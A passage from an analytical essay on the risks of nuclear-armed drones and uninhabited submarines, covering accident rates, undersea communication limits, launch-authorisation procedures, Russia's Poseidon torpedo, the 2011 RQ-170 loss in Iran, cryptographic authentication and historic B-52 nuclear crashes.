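| Class A accidents, Reaper, 2015–2021, estimated hours | 2.1 | 1.8 |
| Class A accidents, all Air Force drones, 2011 | 3.8 | 3.3 |
| DASH losses, Japan, about 1970 | 200 | 175 |
| DASH losses, US Navy, 1968 | 1,250 | 1,095 |

The last row amounts to three crashes a day. No state would fly such a patrol, and the figure mainly shows how much more reliable drones have become. The realistic rows are those above the two for DASH, and their figures are close together. Even at one loss per 100,000 hours, the chance of losing at least one aircraft in a given year is 58%, and over ten years the state should expect to lose about nine. If each carried two bombs, the state would have to find or account for 18.

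Hourly rates do not transfer perfectly from one kind of flying to another. Many accidents happen during take-off and landing, and a drone that stays up for three days takes off and lands less often per hour of flight than one that lands every evening, which would favour the patrol. But long flights over the ocean offer few places to land in an emergency, and an engine problem that a Reaper might survive near its base could put a patrolling drone in the water.

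The calculation also applies to crewed bombers, and a state that kept ten B-52s in the air all year should expect about one serious accident too. But crews tire and every long patrol needs several of them, which puts a practical limit on how many bombers a state can keep in the air. Drones remove that limit, so a state might well fly them for far more hours than it would fly bombers. It would then have more accidents, even if the drones were just as safe per hour.

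### Has better engineering solved the problem?

The best evidence against all of this is in the table, where the loss rate falls by a factor of about 900 between the US Navy's DASH and the Reaper. The two aircraft differ in almost every way, and landing a helicopter on a moving destroyer is much harder than landing on a runway, but a good part of the improvement surely came from features that DASH lacked, such as feedback to the operator and backups for critical parts. In 2011 an Air Force safety engineer also credited redesign for the drones' falling accident rates. By then, flying hours for one type, the MQ-1 Predator, had tripled in four years.

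A nuclear drone could be made more reliable than the Reaper. The Reaper has one engine and one propeller, so the aircraft that failed over the Mediterranean had no backup. Investigators traced another Reaper crash to a wire. Task & Purpose reported that the Air Force requires a test flight after an engine change for most crewed aircraft but not for Reapers, although the investigators found no evidence that the engine change had damaged the wire. A state could build a nuclear drone with two engines, duplicate its controls and maintain it like a bomber. If this cut losses to a tenth of the Reaper's estimated rate, ten drones in constant flight would lose one about every eight and a half years.

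That would be a real achievement, and it would make ordinary accidents a much weaker objection to the platform. But aircraft do not automatically become safer from one year to the next. *New Aviation Mishap Task Force to Examine ‘Concerning’ Rise in Incidents*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, reports data released by Senator Elizabeth Warren showing that rates of Class A aviation accidents across the US military generally rose between 2020 and 2024. Those figures include crewed aircraft, so the rise cannot be attributed to drones.

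New automation also brings new faults. In a US Navy test off California in July 2025, one drone boat stalled, and while officials were trying to fix a software glitch, a second hit it from the side, jumped over its deck and landed back in the water. Weeks earlier, another drone boat suddenly accelerated while a crewed support boat was towing it. The support boat capsized and threw its captain into the water, where rescuers reached him. Dawn's *The US Navy is building a drone fleet to take on China* (2025), which carries a Reuters investigation, cites a person with direct knowledge who blamed both accidents on human error combined with software failures, including breakdowns in communication between the boats' own systems and another company's autonomy software.

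These were prototypes, and tests are meant to find such faults. The Navy does not yet have a mature fleet to compare them with. GAO's *Robotic Autonomous Systems* (2026) found that after several decades of research, the Navy had limited success turning its robotic systems into full acquisition programmes. Unlike an aircraft, a boat whose software stops can usually float where it is until someone arrives.

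A state could measure how reliably its uninhabited aircraft return automatically when they lose their link. It could deliberately cut the link thousands of times on drones carrying dummy weapons. By a standard statistical rule, 3,000 consecutive returns without a failure would show with 95% confidence that the procedure fails less than once in 1,000 attempts. Ten drones would take about 49 years to have that many natural outages, so deliberate trials are the only practical way. Some of the trials would have to take place under jamming, and the testers could use only the jammers they knew about.

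## Can an uninhabited submarine be kept under control?

An uninhabited submarine cannot stay both hidden and in close contact with its controllers for long, because seawater blocks most radio signals and transmitting may give away its position. Crewed missile submarines can operate with little contact because the people aboard can receive an order, check it and carry it out without replying. Without a crew, software has to do that work, and for much of the patrol nobody can supervise it.

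### Radio under the sea

Most radio waves fade within a short distance of entering seawater. The lowest frequencies reach deeper but carry very little information. Singh and Pal's *Submarine Communications* gives the depths in the table below and describes submarines in deep water as "virtually cut off from the outer world". The speeds come from two accounts of US Navy equipment in the 1990s that the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) put online, *Very Low Frequency (VLF)* and *Shipboard Communications Equipment*.

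| Link | Where the submarine's antenna can be | Speed | Can the submarine reply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely low frequency (ELF) | About 100 m down | Very slow | No |
| Very low frequency (VLF) | 8–10 m down | 50 bits per second on each channel | No |
| Satellite | Above the surface | 64,000 bits per second or more, as then planned | Yes |

VLF can easily carry a short order. At 50 bits per second, a 100-character message takes about 16 seconds, but a one-megabyte photograph would take 44 hours. Controllers could therefore order a drone to return but could not steer it around an obstacle. They also could not see what it was doing, because VLF works only from shore to submarine. No submarine can carry a transmitter like the one at the US station in Cutler, Maine, which broadcast with up to a million watts.

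A submarine can stay deeper than its antenna. American missile submarines of the 1990s could receive messages at depth by trailing a floating wire or towing a buoy. Even so, a 1988 U.S. Naval Institute article described the president's links to these submarines as few, fragile and one-way. A proposal in the Naval Submarine League's archive called for a stronger ELF station that would reach deep submarines and control uninhabited undersea vehicles in real time. The vehicles still could not have replied by ELF, and the United States closed its existing ELF stations in 2004.

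Losing contact is normal for a submerged submarine, whereas if a drone aircraft receives nothing for ten minutes, something has probably gone wrong. A submarine hiding at depth can receive messages only if it trails a wire antenna, and even then its controllers do not know whether a message has arrived. If it had to return home every time it lost contact, its patrol would end as soon as it dived. The timer that triggers its return would therefore have to run for hours or days instead of minutes.

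### How a crew manages without replying

*United Kingdom* (Gower, 2019) describes the publicly known part of the British launch procedure. Gower commanded two submarines and later worked on nuclear policy at the Ministry of Defence. Britain keeps one missile submarine on patrol at all times. Only the prime minister can order it to fire, as a defence minister confirmed (UK Defence Journal, *Only PM controls UK nuclear weapons says minister*).

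The order identifies the targets and gives a launch time. Two people handle it together at every stage on shore, and it goes out by several routes, at least one of which should survive a devastating attack on Britain. Aboard the submarine, two officers other than the captain authenticate and decode it using separate cryptographic material. The submarine then moves to a position where it can launch undetected, and fires at the ordered time. Robert Forsyth, who served in Britain's earlier Polaris submarines, says in a published reply to Gower that the captain's key also had to be turned.

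The crew does not acknowledge a launch order. Gower writes that the navy could not tolerate any system that required a reply, because the submarine's greatest strength is that nobody can find it. A prime minister who changes their mind can therefore send a cancelling message but cannot be certain that it will arrive before the launch, so officials would advise holding back a doubtful order until the last safe moment. Even with a crew, a leader controls a hidden submarine mostly by deciding whether to send the order.

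The navy tests the chain with dummy firing messages, which use separate encryption so that no crew can mistake them for real ones. Some drills include a simulated launch. Gower reports that in more than 50 years the system has never failed to deliver a test message when required, but he points out that nobody can test it under the conditions that would follow a nuclear attack.

Britain has a separate arrangement in case no prime minister is left to send an order. Each new prime minister writes four identical letters by hand, one for each missile submarine, according to Naval Gazing's *Letters of Last Resort* (2026). A crew opens its letter only if it concludes that Britain has suffered an attack and that no orders are coming. Otherwise the letters are destroyed unread when the next prime minister takes office. Gower adds that before opening a letter, the captain must complete a long, multistage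 process whose details are secret.

Because of this arrangement, British missiles have no permissive action links. A lock that needed a code from London would defeat the purpose of the letter. Gower says each submarine therefore sails with all the information it needs to launch, so the crew provides much of the protection against unauthorized use that a coded lock provides on an American bomb.

### What software would have to judge

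A machine could take over part of this procedure fairly easily. It can check a cryptographic code, and two separate computers could be required to approve an order. Navigating to a launch position is harder, but engineers can still specify and test the task.

A programmer could store the prime minister's letter in a file, but software would then have to decide when to open it. Silence alone would not show that the government was gone. A crew can repair a faulty receiver, come up and try other frequencies, search for civilian broadcasts and argue about what it has found. Software could scan the same frequencies, but somebody would have to specify in advance what evidence shows that a state has ceased to exist, and there are no past cases to test the rule on. The Soviet Union faced a similar problem with Perimeter and probably left the final decision to officers in a bunker.

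Designers would also have to decide when an uninhabited submarine should break silence. Gower says a missile submarine would transmit only if it could no longer be relied on for its main task. A captain with a leaking valve or a faulty missile has to weigh the danger of the fault against the danger of revealing the submarine. A drone's threshold for transmitting would have to be high enough that it didn't keep exposing itself over trivial faults, but then it might not report a serious one.

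A crew can also refuse an order to fire. Forsyth argues that a captain has a legal duty to judge whether an attack would be disproportionate, but has no chance on patrol to ask the questions he would need answered. He also discloses that he and a fellow officer agreed not to fire unless they had positive signs that Britain was under attack. Gower was appalled, and replied that this insubordination had left "a gaping hole in UK and NATO security". A state that shared Gower's view might prefer a machine, which would carry out any order that passed its checks. But the machine would also carry out a valid order sent by mistake, or one from a leader who had mistaken a false alarm for a real attack.

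### The submarines that navies are building

No publicly known official source links the large uninhabited submarines of the United States or China to nuclear weapons. The US Navy has planned to use the American one, Boeing's Orca, to lay mines. It received the first Orca, a test vehicle, in December 2023.

*China's New Giant Submarine Drone Mothership* (Sutton, 2026) describes two types of Chinese uninhabited submarine being tested off Hainan, 35 and 45 metres long and six to eight times the size of an Orca. Floating docks house them in port and carry them out to sea. A new ship under construction in Shanghai can probably hold four of them in its hangar and lower them into the water on a cradle. *China’s new drone mothership targets US undersea edge* (Honrada, 2026) reports that a second, smaller ship of this kind appeared near Guangzhou in October 2026. Honrada suggests conventional uses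 such as laying mines, watching the seabed and destroying American underwater sensors. China has not declared the programme, so outsiders are inferring its purpose from satellite images.

Another Chinese vessel looks more like a launch platform. Fox and Lion's *China Tests Unique Trimaran Submersible With 16 Missile Tubes* (2026) summarises another report by Sutton, on an uninhabited three-hulled submersible of about 900 tonnes with at least eight missile tubes and probably 16 to 18. The submersible has to surface to launch. Nobody outside China has confirmed which missile it carries, so an enemy who found it during a crisis could not tell whether it was a nuclear platform.

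These vessels also have to refuel. Horowitz and colleagues note that uninhabited undersea vehicles depend on batteries or fuel cells, which limits how long they can stay out. The three-hulled vessel reportedly runs on diesel engines and draws air through a snorkel, so it must periodically come close to the surface. It could listen for orders then at little extra risk.

### Poseidon and the 41-hour journey

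Russia has been open about the nuclear role of Poseidon, its nuclear-powered torpedo. President Vladimir Putin said in 2018 that it would carry "massive nuclear ordnance". In October 2025 he announced that a submarine had launched one and that the torpedo's reactor had run for a time. Reuters cautioned in *Putin says Russia tested Poseidon nuclear-capable super torpedo* (2025) that few details were confirmed.

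The *Khabarovsk*, the first submarine designed to carry Poseidon as standard, put to sea on 17 August 2026, according to Russian military blogs cited in Nilsen's *Russia's doomsday submarine sets sail for the first time* (2026). It reportedly carries six Poseidons, each with a range of 10,000 km and a maximum depth of 1,000 metres. The Russian defence ministry mentions only "robotic systems of various types" in its description, quoted in Janes' *Russia launches submarine Khabarovsk made for robotic systems*.

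The *Khabarovsk* has a crew, and there is no public evidence that Russia could recover a Poseidon after launching it. The torpedo is therefore a delivery vehicle rather than a recoverable platform, but it poses the same control problem because it travels so slowly.

Horowitz and colleagues calculated how long a Poseidon would take to reach New York at its reported top speed of 70 knots (130 km/h). The trip would take about 41 hours from the Denmark Strait, between Greenland and Iceland, and about 57 hours from the Barents Sea. Even from near Bermuda, it would take about ten and a half hours. At 60 knots, the trip from the Denmark Strait would take two days.

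Suppose Russia launches a Poseidon from the strait at noon on Monday and the two governments agree to a ceasefire on Tuesday morning. Unless somebody stops it, the weapon reaches New York at five o'clock on Wednesday morning, by the same clock. An intercontinental ballistic missile would have landed within about half an hour of launch, before anyone could negotiate. Poseidon gives leaders more than a day to change their minds, but they can use that time only if they can recall the weapon.

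Nobody outside Russia knows whether the torpedo could be recalled after launch. Radio signals do not reach a depth of 1,000 metres, so it would have to rise to receive one. If it rose every six hours, it would have six chances to receive a recall order during the 41-hour journey, the last about 650 km from New York. Each rise would give enemy forces a chance to detect it. Horowitz and colleagues also warn that a weapon able to receive instructions is more exposed to hacking and malfunction. The torpedo cannot return, so calling it off would probably mean sinking it with its reactor and warhead.

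How much the ability to recall Poseidon matters depends on when Russia would launch it. Nilsen describes it as a second-strike weapon for use after the first exchange of a nuclear war. By then there might be no ceasefire to preserve, so a recall would be of little use. The danger is greatest if Russia launches it early, as a threat or in a limited war, while both governments are still trying to end the conflict.

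Poseidon might also wait at sea before it attacks. 凤凰网's *核弹头+核动力！“波塞冬”鱼雷将成俄军水下反击王牌* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site, quotes the Russian military analyst Dmitry Boltenkov as saying that it can wait on duty, motionless in the ocean, and set off when it receives a signal. Horowitz and colleagues also mention reports of a seabed launcher. Neither is an official statement, and Boltenkov does not explain how the signal would reach the weapon. A Poseidon that stayed in the sea for months while Russia's leaders decided whether to use it would effectively be on patrol. Unless Russia has some way to retrieve it, that patrol could end only in an attack or in abandoning the weapon.

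### Four ways to stay in touch

A recoverable submarine would need a routine for receiving messages from its controllers. The table is based on the assumption that the submarine's weapons stay locked until a code arrives.

| Design | Longest wait for a recall in normal conditions | Cost in stealth | Cost in control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Come up once a day | 24 hours | An exposed antenna every day, if it reports back | No supervision between contacts |
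| Trail a wire or buoy | Minutes | An object near the surface at all times | No reports unless it transmits |
| Wait on the seabed | Minutes by cable, otherwise indefinite | Low, but a cable leads to it | Nobody nearby to guard it |
| Travel with a crewed escort | Minutes, once the escort has the order | A second vessel to find | Little, while the escort stays close |

A drone that comes up for contact once a day could still match the readiness of British missiles, which are normally at several days' notice to fire. The difficulty is deciding what a missed contact means. If 1% of contacts fail for harmless reasons, independently of one another, a drone that went home after a single miss would abandon about 45% of its 60-day patrols. If it waited for two misses in a row, it would abandon only about one patrol in 170, but it would have gone 48 hours without contact. Even at 10 km/h, it could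 be 480 km from its last known position. In a crisis, leaders would want more frequent contact just when the enemy was searching hardest.

A trailing wire antenna removes most of the delay in receiving orders. In the 1990s, US commanders could interrupt the routine submarine broadcast at any time to send an emergency order. But the wire limits the vessel's speed and depth, and if it snaps, the drone receives nothing. To report back, the drone could release a disposable satellite buoy, as US attack submarines could, and move away before the buoy transmitted. It would carry a limited number of buoys, so controllers might get a status report only every week or two.

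A drone on the seabed is the uninhabited submarine most like a missile silo. It stays where its owners put it, and a cable would let them check its condition without radio. That restores much of a silo crew's control. However, an enemy who found the cable could cut it or follow it to the drone, and no guards could drive out to investigate. Without a cable, the drone would need a buoy or someone nearby to signal to it by sound, which carries little information and, according to Horowitz and colleagues, only over fairly short distances.

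An escort solves the most problems, because it puts people near the weapons again. Its crew could authenticate an order, pass it on by sound or cable, and recover a drone that had broken down. Unlike locked drones on their own, a force whose escort carried the unlock codes and a sealed letter would still work if the shore stations were gone. But Honrada points out that an enemy can track a conspicuous mothership and so find the drones around it. A crewed submarine would be a much quieter escort, but a navy that had to send one could put the missiles aboard it instead.

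## Who controls the weapons after a hijack, capture or crash?

Someone who hijacks a nuclear-armed drone, or finds one on a beach, cannot use its bombs as long as the locks hold and only the leaders have the code. But the owners can no longer guard the bombs or bring them home, and after a crash, whoever reaches the bombs first has physical control of them.

### Four kinds of interference

An enemy can interfere with a drone in four broad ways, and cryptography helps with some of them much more than others.

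| Interference | Effect on the drone | How far cryptography helps |
|---|---|---|
| Jamming | Noise drowns out its signals | Very little, because a coded message is as easy to drown out as a plain one |
| False navigation signals | It works out the wrong position | Partly, if the navigation signals carry their own proof of origin |
| Forged commands | It receives orders from someone posing as its controllers | A great deal, while the keys stay secret |
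| Malicious code | Its own software misbehaves | Partly, by showing that nobody has changed the approved software |

Jamming is usually easy to notice because it cuts the link, but a false position can look normal on the controllers' screens. Authenticating navigation signals does not fully solve this, because an enemy can pick up genuine signals and rebroadcast them to mislead the receiver.

An attacker could get malicious code into a drone without using its radio. Horowitz and colleagues warn that an attacker could plant the code through the software that ground crews use for maintenance, even if the drone never connects to an outside network. They cite Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged centrifuges at an Iranian uranium plant whose control systems were not connected to the internet. An attacker could also plant the code earlier, through a company that supplies parts or programs, which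 is why the Department of Defense has its intelligence agency assess the threat from suppliers.

### What a valid message proves

Encryption hides a message's contents, while authentication shows that the message came from someone who holds the right key and that nobody has altered it. In a common method, the sender attaches a short tag calculated from the message and a secret key. The drone repeats the calculation and rejects the message if the tags differ.

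A long enough tag is practically impossible to guess. A 64-bit tag has about 18 billion billion possible values, so an enemy who sent a million random guesses a second throughout a three-day patrol would have about one chance in 70 million of hitting a valid one. Each message also needs a serial number or timestamp, or an enemy could record a genuine order and resend it later.

A sound authentication system will therefore reject a forged order, but it cannot ensure that a genuine order arrives or show that the software acting on it is free of faults or malicious code. It proves only that the sender had the key, so anyone who steals the key, or a disloyal operator at the ground station, can send messages that pass every check.

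Designers also have to decide which keys the drone carries. If it shares a secret key with its controllers, a captor may be able to extract the key and impersonate them. Giving every drone its own key would limit the damage to one aircraft. Designers could instead use public-key cryptography, where the controllers sign orders with a private key and the drone carries only a public key for checking them. A captor cannot sign orders with the public key, but this method relies on certain mathematical problems being too hard to solve.

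Removing the link would stop forged commands but not false navigation signals or malicious code, and it would rule out recall. A better compromise might be a receiver that accepts only a few commands, such as "come home". Someone who broke into that receiver could end the patrol but could not choose a new destination.

### The cryptography announcement of December 2026

On 5 December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI (2026), two American AI companies, announced weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Their researchers had found them separately while testing unreleased AI models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and have always existed. The companies named no algorithm, withheld their methods and said there was no immediate threat to the public.

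The findings do not affect the US government's post-quantum standards, which are newer methods designed to withstand quantum computers. Five days before the joint statement, Anthropic reported a different, theoretical attack on post-quantum encryption standards. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that independent cryptographers said the attack was not practical. The two companies say the two sets of findings are unrelated.

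In an advisory of 2 December, the US National Security Agency had already urged operators of national security systems to move faster to quantum-resistant encryption. It told them to list the public-key algorithms they use and deal with equipment they cannot update (Otto, 2026, *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*). New national security systems must use quantum-resistant algorithms from 1 January 2027. Officials did not say that anyone had broken current encryption. The next day, experts said there was no evidence that AI had done so (Geller, 2026, *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*).

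There is no public evidence that any of this affects nuclear command links. The companies' statement does not mention them, and outsiders do not know which algorithms the links use.

The episode is still relevant to any platform designed to serve for decades, because cryptography that looks sound when engineers choose it may not stay sound. They would need a way to replace it across the fleet, and every replacement in a nuclear system would need testing and approval. A drone that returns to base has an advantage because ground crews can load new secret keys by hand before each flight, so its link need not depend on public-key cryptography. If the keys are random and nobody reuses them, some authentication methods can withstand any advance in mathematics, although a thief could still steal the keys.

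### The drone that landed in Iran

In late 2011 the United States lost an RQ-170 Sentinel, a stealthy reconnaissance drone, on a secret CIA mission. Officials said they lost contact with it on 29 November (Government Executive, *Officials*, 2011). On 8 December Iranian state television showed what looked like the missing aircraft, largely intact. A former US official confirmed that it was an RQ-170, a type the United States used to watch Iran's nuclear facilities (The Philadelphia Inquirer, *AP source*, 2011).

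It is still not clear why the drone came down. In The Christian Science Monitor's *Iran hijacked US drone, says Iranian engineer*, an unnamed Iranian engineer said Iranian specialists had cut the drone's communications and exploited a weakness in its navigation to guide it to a landing. According to SecurityWeek's summary of the claim, the drone then followed false GPS signals and landed where its navigation system indicated friendly territory.

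Many Americans doubted this. Experts quoted in Iran Times' *Engineer claims drone fooled by fake longitude* said the Iranians would have needed at least three extremely difficult steps, starting with finding a stealth aircraft at up to 50,000 feet (15 km). Some engineers added that the RQ-170 relied mainly on inertial navigation, not GPS. But an unnamed official told the Washington Free Beacon that US reports on the incident pointed to false GPS signals.

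The official American explanation was a malfunction. A congressional official familiar with the CIA's review told Fox News that the drone's data "was not lining up" and that Iranian interference was not the cause. Bad data may have led the operator to land the aircraft by mistake. But the reviewers could not reproduce the fault.

The drone's return-home system makes its loss harder to explain. The defence analyst Loren Thompson told Dawn that the RQ-170 was programmed to fly back to base if it lost its link. An industry executive therefore suspected a "catastrophic" malfunction, but such a failure at high altitude should not have left the aircraft largely intact, as it appeared on television. US officials told ABC News that it had not landed intact, so the pictures may have hidden some of the damage.

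A malfunction seems somewhat more likely than a hack, because the CIA had the drone's data and the Iranian account rests mostly on one anonymous engineer. But the agency had an obvious interest in denying that Iran had hacked the drone. Government Executive noted that officials said there was no evidence of hacking, but that it was unclear how they would know.

Officials had hoped the drone would destroy itself, but it did not, and an Iranian news agency reported that it had also failed to destroy its sensitive data automatically. Fox News raised the possibility that the same faulty data caused both the landing and the failure to destroy the sensitive data. To keep one fault from causing both kinds of failure on a nuclear-armed drone, any device that disables the bombs after a forced landing should have its own sensors and power, separate from the equipment that flies the aircraft.

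After the US lost an RQ-170 Sentinel drone in Iran, US officials considered destroying it with an airstrike or sending a special operations team to retrieve it or blow it up, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *US considered missions to destroy RQ-170 Sentinel drone lost in Iran*. President Obama instead asked Iran to return it, and Iran refused. In 2018, Israel shot down an Iranian drone whose design was largely based on the RQ-170, Israeli media reported.

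With nuclear weapons aboard, the pressure to attack or send in troops would have been far greater. An airstrike might have scattered plutonium, and either operation could have started a war.

### What would a captor gain?

Even if the locks held, a captor would have the bomb's nuclear material, the hardest part of a weapon to obtain, and might try to use it in a different device.

The US Department of Defense has a senior official responsible for policy on improvised nuclear devices that result from losing control of a US weapon. Building such a device would take expertise, equipment and time that few armed groups have, though a state with nuclear engineers might manage it.

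A captor that already had nuclear weapons would have less need for the material and might learn more from the design. It could take the lock apart and look for flaws that might affect every bomb with the same lock. It could also study the aircraft's radios and software. The owners would have to assume that the captor had learned how these systems worked, change keys and codes across the fleet, and perhaps ground the fleet while they did so.

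Any captor would gain bargaining power. It could show the bombs on television, charge a high price for returning them, or claim to have opened the locks. The owners might be confident that this claim was a bluff, but they could not inspect the bombs to prove it.

### Three crashes with crews aboard

Crashes of crewed bombers show what happens to the nuclear weapons on board. In the 1960s, Strategic Air Command kept B-52s carrying nuclear bombs in the air around the clock. Three of the bombers it lost are especially useful for comparison with uninhabited platforms.

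| | Goldsboro, North Carolina, 1961 | Palomares, Spain, 1966 | Thule, Greenland, 1968 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cause | Fuel leak, then a wing failed | Collision with a tanker aircraft | Fire in the cabin |
| Aircrew killed | 3 of 8 | 7 of 11, on both aircraft | 1 of 7 |
| Nuclear bombs aboard | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Bombs whose conventional explosive went off | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Nuclear explosions | 0 | 0 | 0 |

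When the bomber broke up in the air at Goldsboro, the forces on one bomb imitated a deliberate release. The bomb deployed its parachute and went through several of the steps towards detonation. A safety switch that the crew controlled from the cockpit was still set to safe, and the bomb did not explode. In 1969 Parker Jones, a safety engineer at Sandia, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, concluded that this one simple switch had stood between the United States and a major catastrophe.

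The other bomb hit a muddy field at high speed and broke apart. The Air Force dug for it, but water kept flooding the hole, and a part containing uranium is still there. The Air Force bought the right to stop anyone from digging at the site.

Flying without a crew would have saved three lives but probably made little difference to the bombs. The crew contributed mainly by never moving the switch. Ground controllers could do the same by not sending a prearming signal, provided that damaged wiring could not produce one as the aircraft broke up, which modern safety devices are designed to prevent.

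At Palomares the bomber was refuelling when it struck the tanker. Three of its bombs fell on land, and the conventional explosive in two of them went off, scattering plutonium over fields around the village. US forces shipped about 1,400 tonnes of contaminated soil and vegetation to South Carolina. The fourth bomb fell into the Mediterranean. A local fisherman had seen it come down, which helped the US Navy decide where to search, but it still took about 80 days to recover it from a depth of more than 800 metres.

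A drone that refuelled in the air could also collide with a tanker, but its wreck could be harder to find. The bomber's collision happened near a coast in daylight, with many witnesses, and four of the bomber's crew survived. A drone that disappeared over the open ocean at night might have no witnesses. If it flew at 600 km/h and had last reported an hour before it crashed, the wreck could be anywhere in an area of about 1.1 million square kilometres, more than twice the size of Spain. Frequent position reports or a beacon that floated free of the wreck would shrink that area.

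At Thule, foam cushions that a crew member had put near a heating vent caught fire. The cabin filled with smoke and the aircraft lost electrical power, so the crew ejected before they could land at the American base. The bomber flew on with nobody aboard, turned round and hit the sea ice about 12 km from the base. The conventional explosive in all four bombs went off and spread plutonium across the ice. American and Danish workers spent months collecting contaminated snow, ice and wreckage, starting in the dark of the Arctic winter.

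This is the accident that a drone would most likely have avoided, since it would have had no heated cabin or cushions. The crew could not save the aircraft or its bombs. Their main advantage over a drone was that they survived to explain what had happened. Investigators of a drone crash would have to rely on recorded data.

The Thule bomber was there partly to watch over the base's early-warning radar. If the radar's signals stopped, the crew could tell commanders whether someone had attacked the base or communications had merely failed. The political scientist Scott Sagan later pointed out that if the bomber had crashed on the base, commanders might have lost the radar and the crew's reports at once, which would have looked much like the start of a Soviet attack.

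### Why the continuous patrols ended

By 1966 Defense Secretary Robert McNamara wanted to end the airborne alert flights. The early-warning radars were working, long-range missiles had made the airborne bombers less necessary, and stopping the patrols would save about $123 million a year. Strategic Air Command and the Joint Chiefs of Staff objected, and the two sides compromised on four bombers a day. After the Thule crash, the Air Force stopped routine airborne alert flights with nuclear weapons aboard.

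Goldsboro did not stop the patrols, and Palomares led only to a reduction, although Spain also barred nuclear-armed flights from its airspace. The patrols ended only when their military value had fallen and another crash had shown the harm they could cause. Drone patrols would reduce crew costs and avoid crew deaths, but foreign governments would have the same reason to object, because bombs could still fall on their territory.

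### Could a third party start a war?

Horowitz and colleagues also warn of "catalytic" escalation, in which a third party hacks one state's military system and uses it to attack another state, so that the two states turn on each other. They consider this less likely than the other risks. Early in the Cold War, strategists already worried that a smaller country might secretly provoke a war between the United States and the Soviet Union.

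A third party might try to detonate one of the drone's bombs, or it might only send the drone towards another country with its bombs still locked. Detonating a bomb would be extremely hard, because the attacker would need the authorisation code, the operators' signals of intent and a way to work the release controls, all without alerting the owners. An attacker who could do this could probably threaten other nuclear forces too.

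Sending a locked drone off course requires much less. For that to start a war, five things would have to happen:

1. The third party gains enough influence over the drone to change its course.
2. The owners fail to notice, or cannot correct it.
3. The drone reaches the other country's defences.
4. That country's leaders conclude that the owners sent it deliberately.
5. They retaliate before anyone persuades them otherwise.

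The first three steps are plausible. The RQ-170 case shows that a drone can end up in a hostile country while its owners struggle to explain why, though it does not prove that anyone can take over a military drone. The Ukrainian drone that crashed in Estonia in 2025 was a weapon that a third country's interference had probably sent there, apparently by accident.

Estonia did not retaliate against Ukraine, which shows how the fourth step can fail. Its officials had good reason to suspect interference, and Ukraine had no reason to attack Estonia. Two nuclear rivals in a crisis would trust each other less. Still, a single slow aircraft would be an odd way to start a nuclear war. Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who rejected a false warning of five missiles in 1983, later said that a real attack would have involved many more. But a nervous government might fear that one drone was meant to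 kill its leaders.

The fifth step is the least likely if the drone is far away when someone notices the problem. A drone flying at 600 km/h takes five hours to cover 3,000 km. In that time its owners could call the other government, tell it where the drone is and invite it to shoot the drone down.

The other government might not believe that the drone was hacked, because an attacker would make the same claim. In 2011 US military officials said the missing RQ-170 had been flying over western Afghanistan and had glided into Iran after a malfunction. Other officials soon told ABC News that it had been on a secret CIA mission. Even if the first account was true, it left out the drone's mission, which was what the Iranians most wanted to know.

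A crisis also makes all the steps more likely at once. If each step had a one-in-five chance of following from the one before in calm times, the whole chain would succeed in about one attempt in 3,100. If a crisis raised each chance to one in two, the chain would succeed in one attempt in 32, about 100 times as often. These numbers are assumed, and the real chances may be much lower, but an attacker who wanted a war would have good reason to wait for a crisis.

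Such an attacker would also risk retaliation from both states if either discovered the interference, and a neighbouring country that started a war this way could suffer from the war's fallout. Few governments would take these risks, although a small group with nothing to lose might. The two rivals could make the plan less likely to work by agreeing in peacetime how to report a stray drone, how to check the report, and who may shoot the drone down.

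## Why might a state want such platforms anyway?

A nuclear-armed drone could stay in the air long after most bomber crews would have to land, so a state that feared a surprise attack could always keep some of its weapons away from their bases. The drone could also serve as a warning in a crisis, save money, and free a leader from relying on officers who might disobey. Submarines, mobile missiles and crewed bombers offer most of these benefits with less risk of losing control. The case for drones is strongest for a state that cannot build quiet submarines and has little room to hide missiles on land.

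### Outlasting a crew

In 2019 Horowitz and colleagues compared B-2 missions of up to 40 hours with an uninhabited flight of 80 hours. But in 1994 two B-52 crews flew round the world in 47.2 hours, which Air & Space Forces Magazine called the longest jet flight in history. Flights of more than a day have become fairly routine. Seven B-2s flew for 37 hours without landing when they bombed Iran in June 2025, according to the US Eighth Air Force. In 2026 American bombers made 18 round trips of about 30 hours each from the United States to Iran (NDTA's *Epic Fury Bombers Made 18 Round-trip Flights from the U.S. to Strike Iran*).

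A large enough aircraft can also carry a relief crew. In 1949 an American B-50 bomber with 14 people aboard flew round the world in 94 hours, refuelling in the air. That is longer than the 80-hour drone flight, but few states would want to build a bomber with room for 14.

With refuelling, drones might stay up much longer. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (Horowitz, 2026) suggests that uninhabited bombers could fly for weeks or months. No large military aircraft is publicly known to have done this. The 2019 paper cites a 64-day record for a refuelled aircraft, but that aircraft was a Cessna 172, a small propeller plane with people aboard. Solar-powered drones have since flown for about as long, but the best known, Airbus's Zephyr, weighs much less than a typical nuclear bomb.

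Each extra day of flight time also reduces the number of aircraft needed by less than the previous one. Suppose the patrol area is eight hours from base and the state wants ten aircraft there at all times. With 40-hour flights, it needs an average of about 17 aircraft in the air, because each spends 16 of those hours travelling there and back. With 80-hour flights it needs 12 or 13, and with week-long flights about 11.

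Christopher Miller, a retired US general, argued that protecting pilots is not enough reason to remove them from a bomber. He said the aircraft should also be able to do something it could not do with people aboard, such as fly for longer than a crew could endure (Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Manned, Unmanned on the Merits*). This is a sensible test, and a nuclear patrol of several days passes it only if the extra time makes the weapons safer from attack.

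### Surviving a surprise attack

In June 2025 Ukraine attacked Russian bomber bases with drones launched from mobile sites inside Russia. US officials believed that about ten aircraft were destroyed, according to the Arms Control Association's *Russian Strategic Forces Suffer Twin Setbacks*. The confirmed losses were at bases in Siberia and the far north, where neither the long distance from Ukraine nor Russia's air defences had protected parked bombers, some of them nuclear-capable.

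The best argument for keeping nuclear weapons in the air is that an aircraft already on patrol does not need any warning to escape an attack on its base. Bombers on ground alert can escape a missile attack if radar gives their crews a few minutes to take off, but they may get no warning of small drones launched from just outside the base.

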